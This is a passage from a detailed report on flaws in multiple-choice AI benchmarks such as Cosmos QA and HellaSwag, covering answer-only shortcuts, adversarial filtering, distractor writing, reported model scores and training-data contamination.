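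Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. BERT scored 70.1% from the second sentence alone and 88.3% from both. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence to the second raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the model had been getting wrong. In one example, the second sentence is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". With the noun, the model correctly switched its answer to "contradicts", apparently because children near cameras in the training data were usually smiling.

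Feng and colleagues consider such a noun useless to a person, which is debatable because people tend to smile for photographs. But the general point holds, as the possible reverse overlap cue in Cosmos QA illustrates. A test with only the options, or with the options and the question, wouldn't reveal this cue. A test with the passage and options couldn't distinguish use of the cue from real understanding, so builders have to check for such cues one at a time.

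### Language models that see only the options

BERT had to train on incomplete items before it could answer them, but later language models need only a few examples in the prompt. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models, including LLaMA-2 and Mixtral, only the answer options from three benchmarks: ARC (school science questions), MMLU, and HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a short description. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models clearly beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 reached 58.5% accuracy on HellaSwag, the only one of the three where humans wrote the correct answers and a machine wrote the distractors, so the two may differ in style.

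The researchers then tested one possible explanation, that the models had memorised the items. They showed each question with four identical copies of the right answer, or with blank options, and asked for the letter of the right answer. Only a model that remembered the original item could know the letter, and none did much better than the baseline. The test would miss a model that had seen the options in a different order, but the results make simple memorisation unlikely for these models.

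Another possibility was that some options look right by themselves. The models judged each option separately as true or false, and the researchers converted the judgments into a score comparable with ordinary accuracy:

- 0.25 if the model rejected every option
- 0 if it accepted some options but not the gold answer
- 1/*n* if it accepted *n* options including the gold answer

A model that judges each option separately and accepts both the gold answer and one distractor scores 0.5. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than the same models' accuracy when they were given all the options together, so the models must have gained something by comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better when they judged the options separately.

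Finally, the researchers asked each model to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. The models did about as well this way as when they chose an answer directly. The researchers then examined 43 cases from ARC in which LLaMA-2 had written an answerable question and picked the gold answer. In 42% of them, its question meant the same as the original, which never happened when it picked a wrong answer. Inferring the original question therefore explains some of the model's success, but in more than half of these cases it was right for another reason.

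### Reading the models' reasoning

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers more evidence to examine. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs when models saw the full item, but in only 15 when they saw just the answer options. Longer reasoning added little. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC without seeing the questions.

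The researchers sorted 180 of the explanations by strategy. Some strategies were shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, rejected options that were false regardless of the question, used what the options had in common, or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question for an ARC item, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered incorrectly.

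A model's written reasoning may not be what caused its answer. The explanations passed several checks, including one in which GPT-5 predicted a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. This shows that the reasoning fits the answer, but a plausible justification invented afterward would fit it too. The researchers treat the explanations as "soft evidence", which seems right.

The explanations are useful for repairing items, even if they aren't fully reliable, because they can show what to change, while an accuracy figure shows only that an item is guessable. One question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, and its explanation was that the engine was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced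 the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out and was wrong.

### BenchMarker and 12 benchmarks

BenchMarker, a toolkit for checking multiple-choice items, turns this distinction into an automatic procedure. Balepur and colleagues used it to look for three kinds of fault:

- **Shortcuts.** GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the question. A model acting as judge compares the guess with the original. The item has a shortcut if the answer is right but the guessed question doesn't match, with the majority of the three deciding.
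- **Contamination.** A program searches the web for the question and its answer, and a judge decides whether the item appears there.
- **Writing errors.** Judges check the item against 19 rules for writing exam questions.

Suppose the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that picks the can because it is the only drink is using a cue. If the model instead infers from the options that the question is probably about recycling and picks the can for that reason, BenchMarker doesn't count the item as faulty.

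Balepur and colleagues checked the judges against 8,042 human labels. The best judge's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's κ (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.61 for shortcuts, 0.53 for writing errors and 0.44 for contamination. The percentages below are therefore estimates, based on up to 1,000 items per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Subject and source | Right from options alone | Shortcuts | Two or more writing errors | Found online |
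|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Maths, exams | 22 | 20 | 44 | 17 |
| SAT | Maths, exams | 38 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| ARC | Science, exams | 55 | 6 | 43 | 38 |
| MMLU | Many subjects, exams | 49 | 9 | 64 | 45 |
| SuperGPQA | Many subjects, experts and models | 27 | 10 | 77 | 6 |
| OpenBookQA | Science, paid workers | 51 | 21 | 90 | 4 |
| QASC | Science, paid workers | 13 | 4 | 97 | 6 |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense, paid workers | 14 | 4 | 96 | 6 |
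| PIQA | Common sense, paid workers | 88 | 20 | 92 | 5 |
| Social IQa | Common sense, paid workers | 52 | 23 | 95 | 0 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense, models | 84 | 14 | 100 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA | Misconceptions, researchers | 83 | 6 | 97 | 47 |

The largest change is in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Models could answer 83% of its items from the options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts after Balepur and colleagues excluded items where the models had reconstructed the question. The researchers conclude that options-only accuracy by itself overstates how many items are faulty.

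The estimate that 6% of items are faulty is probably too low. Nearly half of TruthfulQA is online, so a model may recognise a set of options and remember the question instead of inferring it. The models also guessed the question after choosing an answer, so a model could pick an option because of its wording and then write a sensible question to fit it. The true share of faulty items is likely to be between 6% and 83%, and the method can't narrow that range much further.

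### Writing errors and rankings

The 19 rules come from research on nursing exams. They fall into three groups:

- **The question** should have one clear focus, state the whole problem without relying on the options, use clear language, and leave out unnecessary information. It shouldn't be negative or contain a blank to fill in.
- **The options** should include exactly one best answer and only plausible distractors. They should match in grammar and length, and numbers should be in order. Combinations such as "A and B only", "all of the above" and "none of the above" are not allowed.
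- **Giveaways** to avoid are a correct answer that repeats words from the question, options that logic alone can rule out, a correct answer that combines elements of the distractors, absolute terms such as "always", and vague ones such as "often".

The most common errors were unclear or indirect questions, mismatched grammar and implausible distractors. Exam questions had fewer errors than questions written by paid workers, but more of the exam questions were online.

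Ten models averaged 75% on items with two or more writing errors and 83% on the others, and accuracy was lower on the items with errors in all 11 benchmarks that had both kinds. Accuracy was 77% both on items with shortcuts and on items without them. When Balepur and colleagues removed the items with shortcuts, or those found online, the ranking of the ten models didn't change. When they removed the items with writing errors, some models moved by up to two places. The correlation between the old and new rankings was then 0.927, compared with an average of 0.986 when they removed the same number of items at random.

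Balepur and colleagues therefore advise researchers to fix writing errors first, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The top models that changed places had similar scores, between 93.7% and 96.1% on the cleaned items. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, but Gemini models had judged 12 of the 19 rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had judged seven of those. If a model tends to label items unclear when it has trouble answering them, removing those items will raise its score. The two smaller Gemini models stayed in the last two places, so the family shows no sign of a general advantage. Repeating the analysis with judges that aren't in the ranking would show whether the choice of judges affected the result.

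### Repairs that added new faults

Balepur and colleagues also checked three revised benchmarks. In GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of HellaSwag, the share of items with more than one correct answer fell from 18% to 4%, and the share with options of unequal length fell from 52% to 43%. But the share with mismatched grammar rose from 68% to 79%, perhaps because a program chose which items to keep. MMLU-Redux, which corrects wrong answers in MMLU, had about the same rate of writing errors as the original.

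MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding distractors written by language models, and average accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. Some of that drop came from bad items. The share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a distractor that was also correct rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The gold answer is "zero", and one of the new distractors is "does not change".

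GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen each tried to repair TruthfulQA items after seeing a list of the items' errors. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items contained a new error. A revised benchmark therefore needs to go through every check again, including those the original passed.

### Applying the checks to Cosmos QA

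The 12 benchmarks did not include Cosmos QA. Social IQa is probably the most similar to it, but its situations are much shorter than Cosmos QA's blog passages, so its 23% shortcut rate is at most a rough guide.

BenchMarker would also need changes to evaluate a passage-based test. About 72% of Cosmos QA's items contain "none of the above", which would automatically break one of BenchMarker's rules. The rule against unnecessary information makes little sense when part of the task is finding the relevant detail in a blog post. More importantly, BenchMarker doesn't penalize an item when a model can infer the missing question, because answering a science question still tests science even if the model has to infer the question. But a model that infers a Cosmos QA question and answers it from general knowledge has done so without using the passage.

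A better check for Cosmos QA would keep the question and hide only the passage. Several current models not trained on the dataset could each answer every item a few times, with the options in a different order each time. If most of them consistently chose the gold answer, the item would go to a person, who could change the options, rewrite the question or discard the item. The check would work best on new items before publication, when no model can have seen them.

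## Using models to select or write harder options

In Cosmos QA, Huang and colleagues used BERT only to pick a question's weakest distractor, which they then replaced with "none of the above." Other benchmark builders have used models for far more of the work, because people leave regularities in the answers they write and are slow to write the three good wrong answers that a four-option question needs.

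### Filtering machine-written endings

*Adversarial filtering* means using a model to select options or items that the model finds hard. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *Swag*, introduced it to build SWAG, a dataset of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. Each question comes from two consecutive captions. The context is the first caption plus the subject of the second, and the right answer is the rest of the second caption. A language model then wrote 1,023 other endings for each context, and the filter reduced these to nine:

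1. Split the dataset at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the 80% to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In each item of the 20%, find the current distractors that the classifier scores below the real ending. Replace two of them with unused endings that score higher than the ones they replace.
4. Repeat with a new random split until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

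The table follows one item through two rounds. The context is "The mixer creams the butter. Sugar". The first five endings are from the SWAG paper. The last ending and all the scores are invented. A high score means the ending looks like a real caption. To keep the example small, the item has two distractors and the filter replaces one per round.

| Ending | Origin | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
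| is added to the mixing bowl | Real caption | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| is putting vegetable fruits | Generated | 0.05, removed | – |
| is using a red sponge to add eggs and parsley | Generated | 0.35, kept | 0.30, removed |
| is placed in the oven | Generated | 0.75, added | 0.65, kept |
| is put on top of the vegetables | Generated | 0.50, unused | 0.50, unused |
| is beaten into the butter | Invented | 0.65, unused | 0.70, added |

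After two rounds, both distractors score higher than the real ending, so the classifier gets the item wrong. But beating sugar into butter is what a cook would do next, so that distractor is also a correct answer. The classifier scores how natural an ending looks, not whether it is false, so the filter tends to favor distractors that are correct. People therefore have to check the results. Here, a checker would reject the ending about sugar and butter and could replace it with the one about vegetables.

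SWAG's real classifier combined four small models that used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length and common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Workers then saw the real ending among five filtered ones, chose the best two, and labelled each ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish. They labelled a third of the generated endings likely. Zellers and colleagues excluded generated endings that a worker had ranked best or labelled gibberish, but one labelled likely could still serve as a wrong answer. After the first 1,000 items, they used one worker per item because agreement seemed high, although Krippendorff's α for the ranking was only 0.43.

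On 100 SWAG questions, a single worker scored 82.8% and a majority vote of five scored 88.0%. The best model scored 59.2% on the test set. The filter had removed many of the simplest cues. A classifier that counts words and short phrases scored 29.0% on SWAG, where chance is 25%. The same kind of classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI, whose sentences people wrote and where always giving the most common label would score 34.3%.

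### BERT and HellaSwag

BERT came out soon after SWAG and reached 86.7% accuracy on it. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how in a follow-up paper, *HellaSwag*. BERT still scored 74.8% when given only the endings. With the context intact but the words in each ending shuffled, its accuracy fell by less than ten points. BERT had evidently learned which words real captions tend to use.

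The researchers then ran the filter again with BERT-Large, the larger version of BERT, as the classifier. With endings from SWAG's original generator, the classifier's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because too many of the endings were recognisably machine-made. With endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, accuracy fell below 30%. A filter can only choose among the endings it receives, so the generator's quality limits what filtering can achieve.

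HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write endings and BERT-Large to filter them. It has 70,000 items, some from ActivityNet video captions and the rest from WikiHow how-to articles. Workers again saw six endings, and over several rounds the researchers replaced the machine-written ones that seemed realistic. They then kept the items on which people agreed most. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after this work.

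| Source | People, before | BERT-Large, before | People, after | BERT-Large, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video captions | 60 | 25.5 | 94.0 | 51.7 |
| How-to articles | 93.5 | 41.1 | 96.5 | 45.0 |

Before the human checks, people got 40% of the video items wrong, so the filter had let through many endings that seemed as good as the real one. BERT-Large's accuracy on these items doubled after the checks. Much of the difficulty the filter created therefore came from ambiguity, and a builder who measures only the model's accuracy would mistake the low score for success.

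On the finished test, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%. Zellers and colleagues aimed for what they call a "Goldilocks" zone, in which people find the generated text ridiculous but models can't tell it from real text. This design made the benchmark temporary, because nonsensical distractors stop being difficult once models can recognise nonsense.

### The audit and GoldenSwag

In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for faults in all 10,042 items of HellaSwag's validation set, which most people use as the test set.

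| Fault | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Nonsensical wrong option | 84.5% |
| Nonsensical right option | 1.5% |
| Ungrammatical wrong option | 39.4% |
| Ungrammatical right option | 6.1% |
| Another option equally correct | 21.1% |

Each item has three wrong options and one right one, so more items would contain a flawed wrong option than a flawed right one even if both kinds were equally good. But in that case, only about 4% of items would contain a nonsensical wrong option and about 17% an ungrammatical one. The labels come from a single model, though the share of items it labeled as having a second right answer is close to the 18% that BenchMarker's judges found.

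Chizhov and colleagues emphasise that, on average, 68% of models' predictions stayed the same without the context. But a prediction can also stay the same because the context supports an option that already looked best, so the loss of accuracy is a clearer measure. Qwen-2.5, with 32 billion parameters, scored 92% with the full item and about 70% when meaningless filler text replaced the context. The formula for passage dependence gives (92 − 70)/(92 − 25), or 0.33, compared with 0.27 for BERT on Cosmos QA. The comparison is rough because the two models differ greatly and BERT had trained on items without passages. Still, it does not suggest that filtered machine-written options made the context much more necessary than workers' options did.

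The audit led PleIAs, the company where several of the auditors work, to publish *GoldenSwag* (2025), a subset of about 1,530 items that keeps only 15% of the validation set. In a later version of their paper, Chizhov and colleagues warn that removing HellaSwag's faulty items would take out most of the video captions and leave mainly tutorials. Other builders have adopted GoldenSwag despite this narrower coverage and the mismatched grammar that BenchMarker found in it. For example, *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of tests for Finnish language models, includes 1,000 of its items in a corrected machine translation.

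### Removing whole items

Replacing options requires a large supply of spare ones, which a dataset written by people doesn't have. *WinoGrande* (2019), in which a model chooses which of two candidates fills a blank in a sentence, introduced *AFLite*, which removes entire items instead. *AFLite* also needs less compute because it doesn't retrain a large model in every round.

The builders first fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of their 53,000 items and discarded those. RoBERTa then converted each remaining item into a list of numbers, its internal representation of the text. Simple linear classifiers trained on random subsets of these lists and predicted the answers to items outside their subset. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, give each item *i* a predictability score:

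*p*(*i*) = correct predictions for *i* / all predictions for *i*

AFLite scores each item by the share of classifiers that predict its answer correctly without having trained on it. If 18 out of 20 are right, the score is 0.9. AFLite removes the items with the highest scores, if those scores exceed a set threshold, and trains new classifiers on what is left. It stops when too few items exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

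On SNLI, this reduced the training data from 550,000 items to 182,000, and the accuracy of a RoBERTa model on the filtered version fell from 92% to 62%. To find out whether the remaining items were better or only harder, Le Bras and colleagues trained one model on them, one on all of SNLI, and one on a random 182,000 items. They then tested each on other datasets. One of these, HANS, contains sentence pairs that share many words although the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. These are some of the accuracies in percent:

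| Test | All items | Random third | Filtered third |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, second sentence copies a stretch of the first | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, second sentence reuses words from the first | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| Questions needing world knowledge and common sense | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |

Training on the filtered items did make the model rely less on shared words. But on the questions that need common sense, the model trained on a *random* third did best. AFLite seems good at removing a certain kind of shortcut, but there is little evidence here that the remaining items require more common sense.

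The score also doesn't show why an item is predictable. A linear classifier may succeed because a distractor was written carelessly or because the inference is very common, such as that someone who orders a pizza is hungry. A test of everyday reasoning should keep some items that rely on common inferences. The method is also wasteful. If it removed the same share of Cosmos QA as of SNLI, about 11,800 of the 35,588 items would remain, and some $10,000 of the $15,300 spent on writing would be lost. Using the scores to choose items for a person to repair would save more of that work.

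### Building in one model's weaknesses

If BERT selects the options, the test fills up with whatever confuses BERT. This makes comparisons with other models unfair to BERT, and a later model without the same weaknesses may find the test easy. (The same problem arises when people write questions to defeat a live model.)

Zellers and colleagues partly tested this while building HellaSwag. They filtered one version of the how-to items with BERT-Base and another with BERT-Large, which is three times the size. BERT-Large scored 63% on the first version and about 41% on the second. However, it still scored higher than every other model on the finished HellaSwag, despite having been the filter. The model that had scored 59% on SWAG scored only 33% on HellaSwag.

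In 2019, the weaker models shared BERT-Large's weaknesses, and filtering with it didn't change their ranking. The objection is stronger for models that are about as strong as the filter but built differently, and for all later models. A builder can reduce the problem by filtering with several unrelated models and leaving them all out of the published comparison, but the test will still become outdated.

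### Wrong options that people wrote as right ones

Some builders avoid model-generated text. CommonsenseQA takes most of its options from ConceptNet. Its workers wrote one question for each of three related concepts, so each concept is the correct answer to one question and a distractor in the other two. The workers then added two more distractors to each question, one from ConceptNet and one they wrote themselves.

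This leaves few cues to the correct answer in the options. Given only the options, BenchMarker's models did no better than chance on CommonsenseQA but answered most HellaSwag items correctly. But related concepts may also be good answers, which may help explain why Palta and colleagues' raters often preferred a distractor. ConceptNet's short phrases also don't suit questions about a passage, where a good answer is usually a clause about particular people.

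Alikhani, Bagherifard and colleagues (2025), in *PERCOR*, drew complete clauses from the right answers to other items. PerCoR has 106,000 items in Persian. Each is a piece of text from a website, cut at a conjunction such as "because" or "but", and the task is to choose the original continuation. To find distractors, the researchers converted every text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They scored continuation *j* as a distractor for item *i* as follows:

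*s* = *α* cos(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>j</sub>*) + *β* cos(*y<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>j</sub>*) + (1 − *α* − *β*) cos(*z<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>j</sub>*)

Here *x<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>i</sub>* and *z<sub>i</sub>* are the embeddings of the item's opening text, its right answer, and the two together, and *y<sub>j</sub>* is the embedding of the candidate. The cosine measures how similar two embeddings are. The weights *α* and *β* set how much each similarity counts, and the researchers tried 30 pairs of weights to find the pair that made GPT-4o-mini least accurate. They then picked three distractors at random from the 20 highest-scoring candidates.

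Researchers tested the method on English by replacing HellaSwag's machine-written endings with real endings from other items. An easier version skipped the three closest candidates and sampled from the next 20, while a harder one sampled from the closest ten. People answered 200 items from each version.

| Version of HellaSwag | Accuracy of people | Change for GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
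| Original | 90% | – |
| Easier | 89.5% | 5 to 7 points lower |
| Harder | 83% | 14 to 16 points lower |

Alikhani and colleagues conclude that the models had been using stylistic cues in the generated endings. The easier version is better evidence for this because people did about as well on it as on the original. People lost seven points on the harder version, so some of the models' loss there probably comes from distractors that are also acceptable answers. The researchers say that people may still need to remove ambiguous items. Gemma's score fell about as much as GPT-4o-mini's, although only GPT-4o-mini had influenced the weights, which suggests that the method depends less on one model than SWAG's filter did.

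The approach needs a large pool of answers. Eltahir and colleagues found that models easily rejected right answers taken from other passages, and the search for close matches is meant to make these answers harder to reject. In a dataset of blog stories, many of the borrowed answers would still mention a baby, a boss or a pair of shoes that the passage doesn't mention. Cosmos QA's short, general answers, such as "he has a physical disability", would be easier to reuse.

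### Options written by current language models

Current models write fluent English, so they can produce distractors without the broken grammar of SWAG and HellaSwag. *SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds science tests on request. The system selects existing questions with known answers, and a language model turns them into multiple-choice items by adding wrong options.

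Claude Opus 4.6 judged 500 of these items. It gave the distractors an average of 7.9 out of 10 for scientific plausibility and 8.7 for resisting elimination by superficial cues. When the same model had to answer from the options and a simplified question, without the supporting scientific context, it scored 22%, which is about chance. This is much better than HellaSwag's result, but it is easier to achieve with scientific material, because general knowledge is less useful for working out which of four measurements came from an experiment than for working out why someone might clean out a cupboard.

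Three master's students also checked 50 chemistry items and gave them an average of 0.92 for correctness. With so few items, the true figure could easily be 0.85. An item failed if the question or marked answer was wrong, or if another option was *significantly* better, so an item with two equally good answers could pass. A second right answer is a known risk of this method, and some of the distractors added in MMLU-Pro had this problem.

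Having a model write only the wrong options seems safer than having it write everything. Gu and colleagues compared how different tests ranked ten models with how expert-made tests in 11 subjects ranked them. The average rank correlation was 0.66 for SciCustom, in which a model writes only the wrong options, and 0.15 for tests that GPT-5 wrote without source material. SciCustom's topics were also chosen more carefully, so the origin of the answers explains only part of the difference.

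A more capable model may write worse distractors for commonsense inference. When a question asks for the most plausible explanation of an event, making an option more convincing also brings it closer to being correct, whereas a chemistry distractor can be convincing and still be false. A builder could ask the model for explanations that one detail of the passage rules out, like STARC's option based on a misunderstanding, and have it name that detail so that a checker can confirm that it rules out the option.

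### Cost, naturalness and dependence on a model

Cosmos QA paid workers about 43 cents per item to write the question and all the answers, and paid three checkers a combined 30 cents per item. A model can supply the wrong answers for almost nothing, but this saves only part of the writing cost and may raise the checking cost. HellaSwag paid up to 37 cents per checking task and needed several rounds to make the video items answerable. Reusing answers from other items, as PerCoR does, is probably the cheapest method, as long as the builder still pays for checking.

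Options sound most alike when the same kind of writer produces all of them for the same task. CommonsenseQA, PerCoR and Social IQa's switched answers come close to this. When workers deliberately write wrong answers, the results are fluent but often differ in tone from their right answers. Current models are fluent too, but if a person writes the gold answer and a model writes the other three, a test-taker may learn to pick the human sentence, as BERT did with SWAG. Having the same model rephrase all four options would remove much of that difference, though someone would have to check that the gold answer kept its meaning.

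Adversarial filtering depends heavily on a model's mistakes, while hand-written options and those from ConceptNet don't depend on them at all. The dependence is harder to see with model-written options. A model may be unusually good at rejecting distractors it wrote itself, which would favour it and closely related models in a ranking. Builders can check for this by having two unrelated models write distractors for the same few hundred questions and comparing how each model scores on both sets.

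## What scores on these benchmarks show

In 2019, Huang and colleagues' best model scored 25.6 percentage points below the human baseline on Cosmos QA. Fine-tuned models closed most of that gap within two years. The strongest models of 2026 are harder to assess because nobody seems to have published their Cosmos QA scores.

### Accuracy from 2019 to 2025

| Year | Model | Method | Accuracy | Source |
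|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT with extra attention layers | Fine-tuned | 68.4% | Huang and colleagues |
| 2021 | RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | 79.4% | Vania and colleagues |
| 2021 | UNICORN | Fine-tuned | 91.8% | Wizwand (below) |
| 2022 | DeBERTa, large | Fine-tuned | 87.8% | Ashida and Sugawara |
| 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B | Plain prompt | 36.8% | Bo and colleagues (below) |
| 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B | Best optimised prompt | 84.8% | Bo and colleagues |
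| 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned, with a trained prompt writer | 92.25% | Bo and colleagues |
| 2019 | People, majority of three | – | 94.0% | Huang and colleagues |

Already in 2019, ordinary BERT scored 68.9%, slightly above the 68.4%, when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it first on SWAG and then on Cosmos QA.

UNICORN has 11 billion parameters and was trained on several commonsense datasets, including CosmosQA. It scored 91.8%, according to Wizwand's *Reading Comprehension on CosmosQA (test)*, a list of results collected from papers. This is 2.2 points below the human figure, which is within that figure's margin of error. The human figure is also a majority vote, so UNICORN may already have done better than a typical worker.

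The public leaderboard took predictions for the official test set, whose answers were not released. Its host, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), announced that it would archive its leaderboards in mid-May 2025 and accept no new submissions. Researchers can still test models on the development set in the public release (2,985 items, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue) or on their own split, but the answers to those items are public.

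Scores on these benchmarks depend heavily on how researchers run the test. The most informative recent scores come from *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (Bo, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used its own split. Without extra training or prompt improvements, Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.8% and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 25.0%, the same as guessing. Better prompts alone raised these scores to 84.8% and 72.9%. Rewording a prompt can't improve a model's common sense by that much, so the low scores probably reflect answers in the wrong form, which exact-match scoring counts as errors. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the 3B model's score only to 52.05%, well below what the much smaller BERT had reached in 2019.

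Even the 84.8% depends on prompt optimisation, which uses questions with known answers to find wording that works, so a user who simply asked the questions would not get the same score. The 92.25% came from a system in which one trained model writes a new prompt for each item and another answers the item. One item asks why a doctor is covering calls in an intensive care unit this month. The prompt-writing model added the instruction to "Consider the details about the rotation of responsibilities". The passage never mentions a rotation, but one of the options is that the job's schedule rotates monthly. The prompt-writing model evidently drew on the options and partly answered the question, so the score reflects the work of both models.

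Results from 2026 are scarce. In spring 2026, Wizwand's leaderboard *Commonsense Question Answering on CosmosQA* had 18 entries dated to March, ranging from 70.6% to 82.4%, but it doesn't name the models. It listed no score above 91.8%, so it did not include the result from Bo and colleagues.

RACE scores give a rough idea of how well prompted models do on passage-based tests. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B scored 91.1% on RACE after seeing three worked examples, compared with about 88% for Ashida and Sugawara's fine-tuned DeBERTa. Asking for written reasoning made no real difference to Qwen's score, but it raised GPT-OSS-20B's from 67.3% to 82.7%. The strongest current models can probably answer most Cosmos QA items too, but they could still score below UNICORN if they haven't learned the dataset's patterns, such as how rarely "none of the above" is correct.

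### What the 2019 model got wrong

Huang and colleagues examined 100 of their best model's errors on the development set. The last column below shows each share of those errors multiplied by the model's overall error rate of 31.7%.

| Kind of error | Share of errors | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| Choice goes against human common sense | 33% | 10.5% |
| Complex context | 30% | 9.5% |
| Multi-step inference | 19% | 6.0% |
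| "None of the above" | 14% | 4.4% |
| Not classified | 4% | 1.3% |

The hospital item is the paper's example of a complex context. To answer it, a reader has to connect the woman's earlier suicide attempt with her making the bed and taking the elevator to the top floor, and infer that she is about to try again. The daycare item is the paper's example of a choice that goes against common sense, but the model's answer to it is also defensible. Some errors in the largest group may therefore be disagreements about the gold answer.

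This breakdown is out of date, because a model that scores 92% makes fewer errors in total than the 2019 model made in the largest group alone. No comparable analysis of a later model seems to exist. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) uses Cosmos QA, but to rate models' written reasoning on qualities such as faithfulness and repetition. It reports no values for commonsense errors or missing steps on this dataset, probably because those measures need a reference explanation for each item.

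A model can score high overall and still have a specific weakness. "None of the above" is the correct answer to 8.4% of the test items. A model that got all of those wrong and everything else right would score 91.6%, almost the same as UNICORN. UNICORN is unlikely to have failed in that way, but its overall score isn't enough to rule it out.

### Three explanations for a high score

A model may score 92% because it can draw the inferences, because it saw the items or thousands of similar ones during training, or both. It may also be right about the 8% of items it was marked wrong on, and the gold answers wrong.

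New items are the best way to separate a model's ability from its exposure to the benchmark. Researchers could have new writers follow the original instructions with recent blog posts, then compare scores on the old and new items. If people do equally well on both sets and the model does worse on the new one, exposure probably raised its score on the old one. Altered passages, like the one suggested earlier for the daycare item, would also help.

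Researchers could test for label noise by giving new people a mixture of items the model got wrong and items it got right, without showing them the model's answers. If the model missed 80 items out of 1,000, and most people chose its answer over the gold answer on 50 of them, then most of its apparent errors would be faults in the labels. If people also rejected the gold answer on some of the items the model got right, that would suggest the model had learned patterns peculiar to the dataset.

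Wrong gold answers can also make a high score suspicious. If 10% of the gold answers were wrong, a perfect reader would score about 90%, and a model's score of 95% would need some explanation other than good reading. Nobody has measured this error rate for Cosmos QA, so it isn't clear whether 92% is close to a perfect reader's score or above it.

### Looking for Cosmos QA in training data

*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes training data that contains only a test example's input (for Cosmos QA, this would be the passage, question and options) from training data that also contains the answer. The effect of contamination on scores varies. GPT-3 did only 1–2% worse on the parts of PIQA and ReCoRD that its training data didn't contain, but 6% worse on the clean part of SQuAD, where 94% of the test examples were contaminated.

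*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) provides the most direct measurement for Cosmos QA. It searched four large collections of training text (C4, OSCAR, The Pile and RedPajama) for examples from many benchmarks, and found 0.00% of Cosmos QA in each. But RedPajama contained all of COPA, a test of cause and effect, while the other three collections contained at most 1.2% of it. Since a benchmark can be fully present in one collection and nearly absent from others, a clean result applies only to the text searched.

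Such a search can also miss a lot. It looks for complete matching strings, so it could overlook an item in a different format, according to *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024). That report compiles 566 entries from 23 contributors, and it doesn't list Cosmos QA among the benchmarks with development or test items in a training collection. This adds little independent evidence, since the list covers several of the same collections. Cosmos QA is also not among the six test sets that *Dolma* (2024) names as fully contained in the newer collection it describes.

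Exposure through *instruction tuning*, which trains a model on many tasks written as instructions, is more likely. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2022) used Cosmos QA as one source for its collection of 61 tasks and 193,000 examples. Cosmos QA is also in FLAN, Google's much larger collection. A model trained on FLAN has probably seen many Cosmos QA training items, even if the researchers who later test it only write a prompt. The distinction between "fine-tuned" and "prompted" is therefore much less clear for recent models than it was in 2019.

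Ai2's open models show how large this exposure could be. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 17 billion tokens of FLAN in the pool for *mid-training*, a late stage that uses smaller amounts of higher-quality text. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 5 billion tokens from FLAN, 5% of the model's mid-training mix. Both models' developers tried to remove benchmark items. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that for OLMo 2 this meant removing the training, validation and test examples of "evaluation benchmarks". If Cosmos QA wasn't one of those benchmarks, its items could have remained. Ai2 publishes the data, so anyone could search it for these items, which is impossible for models whose training data is secret.

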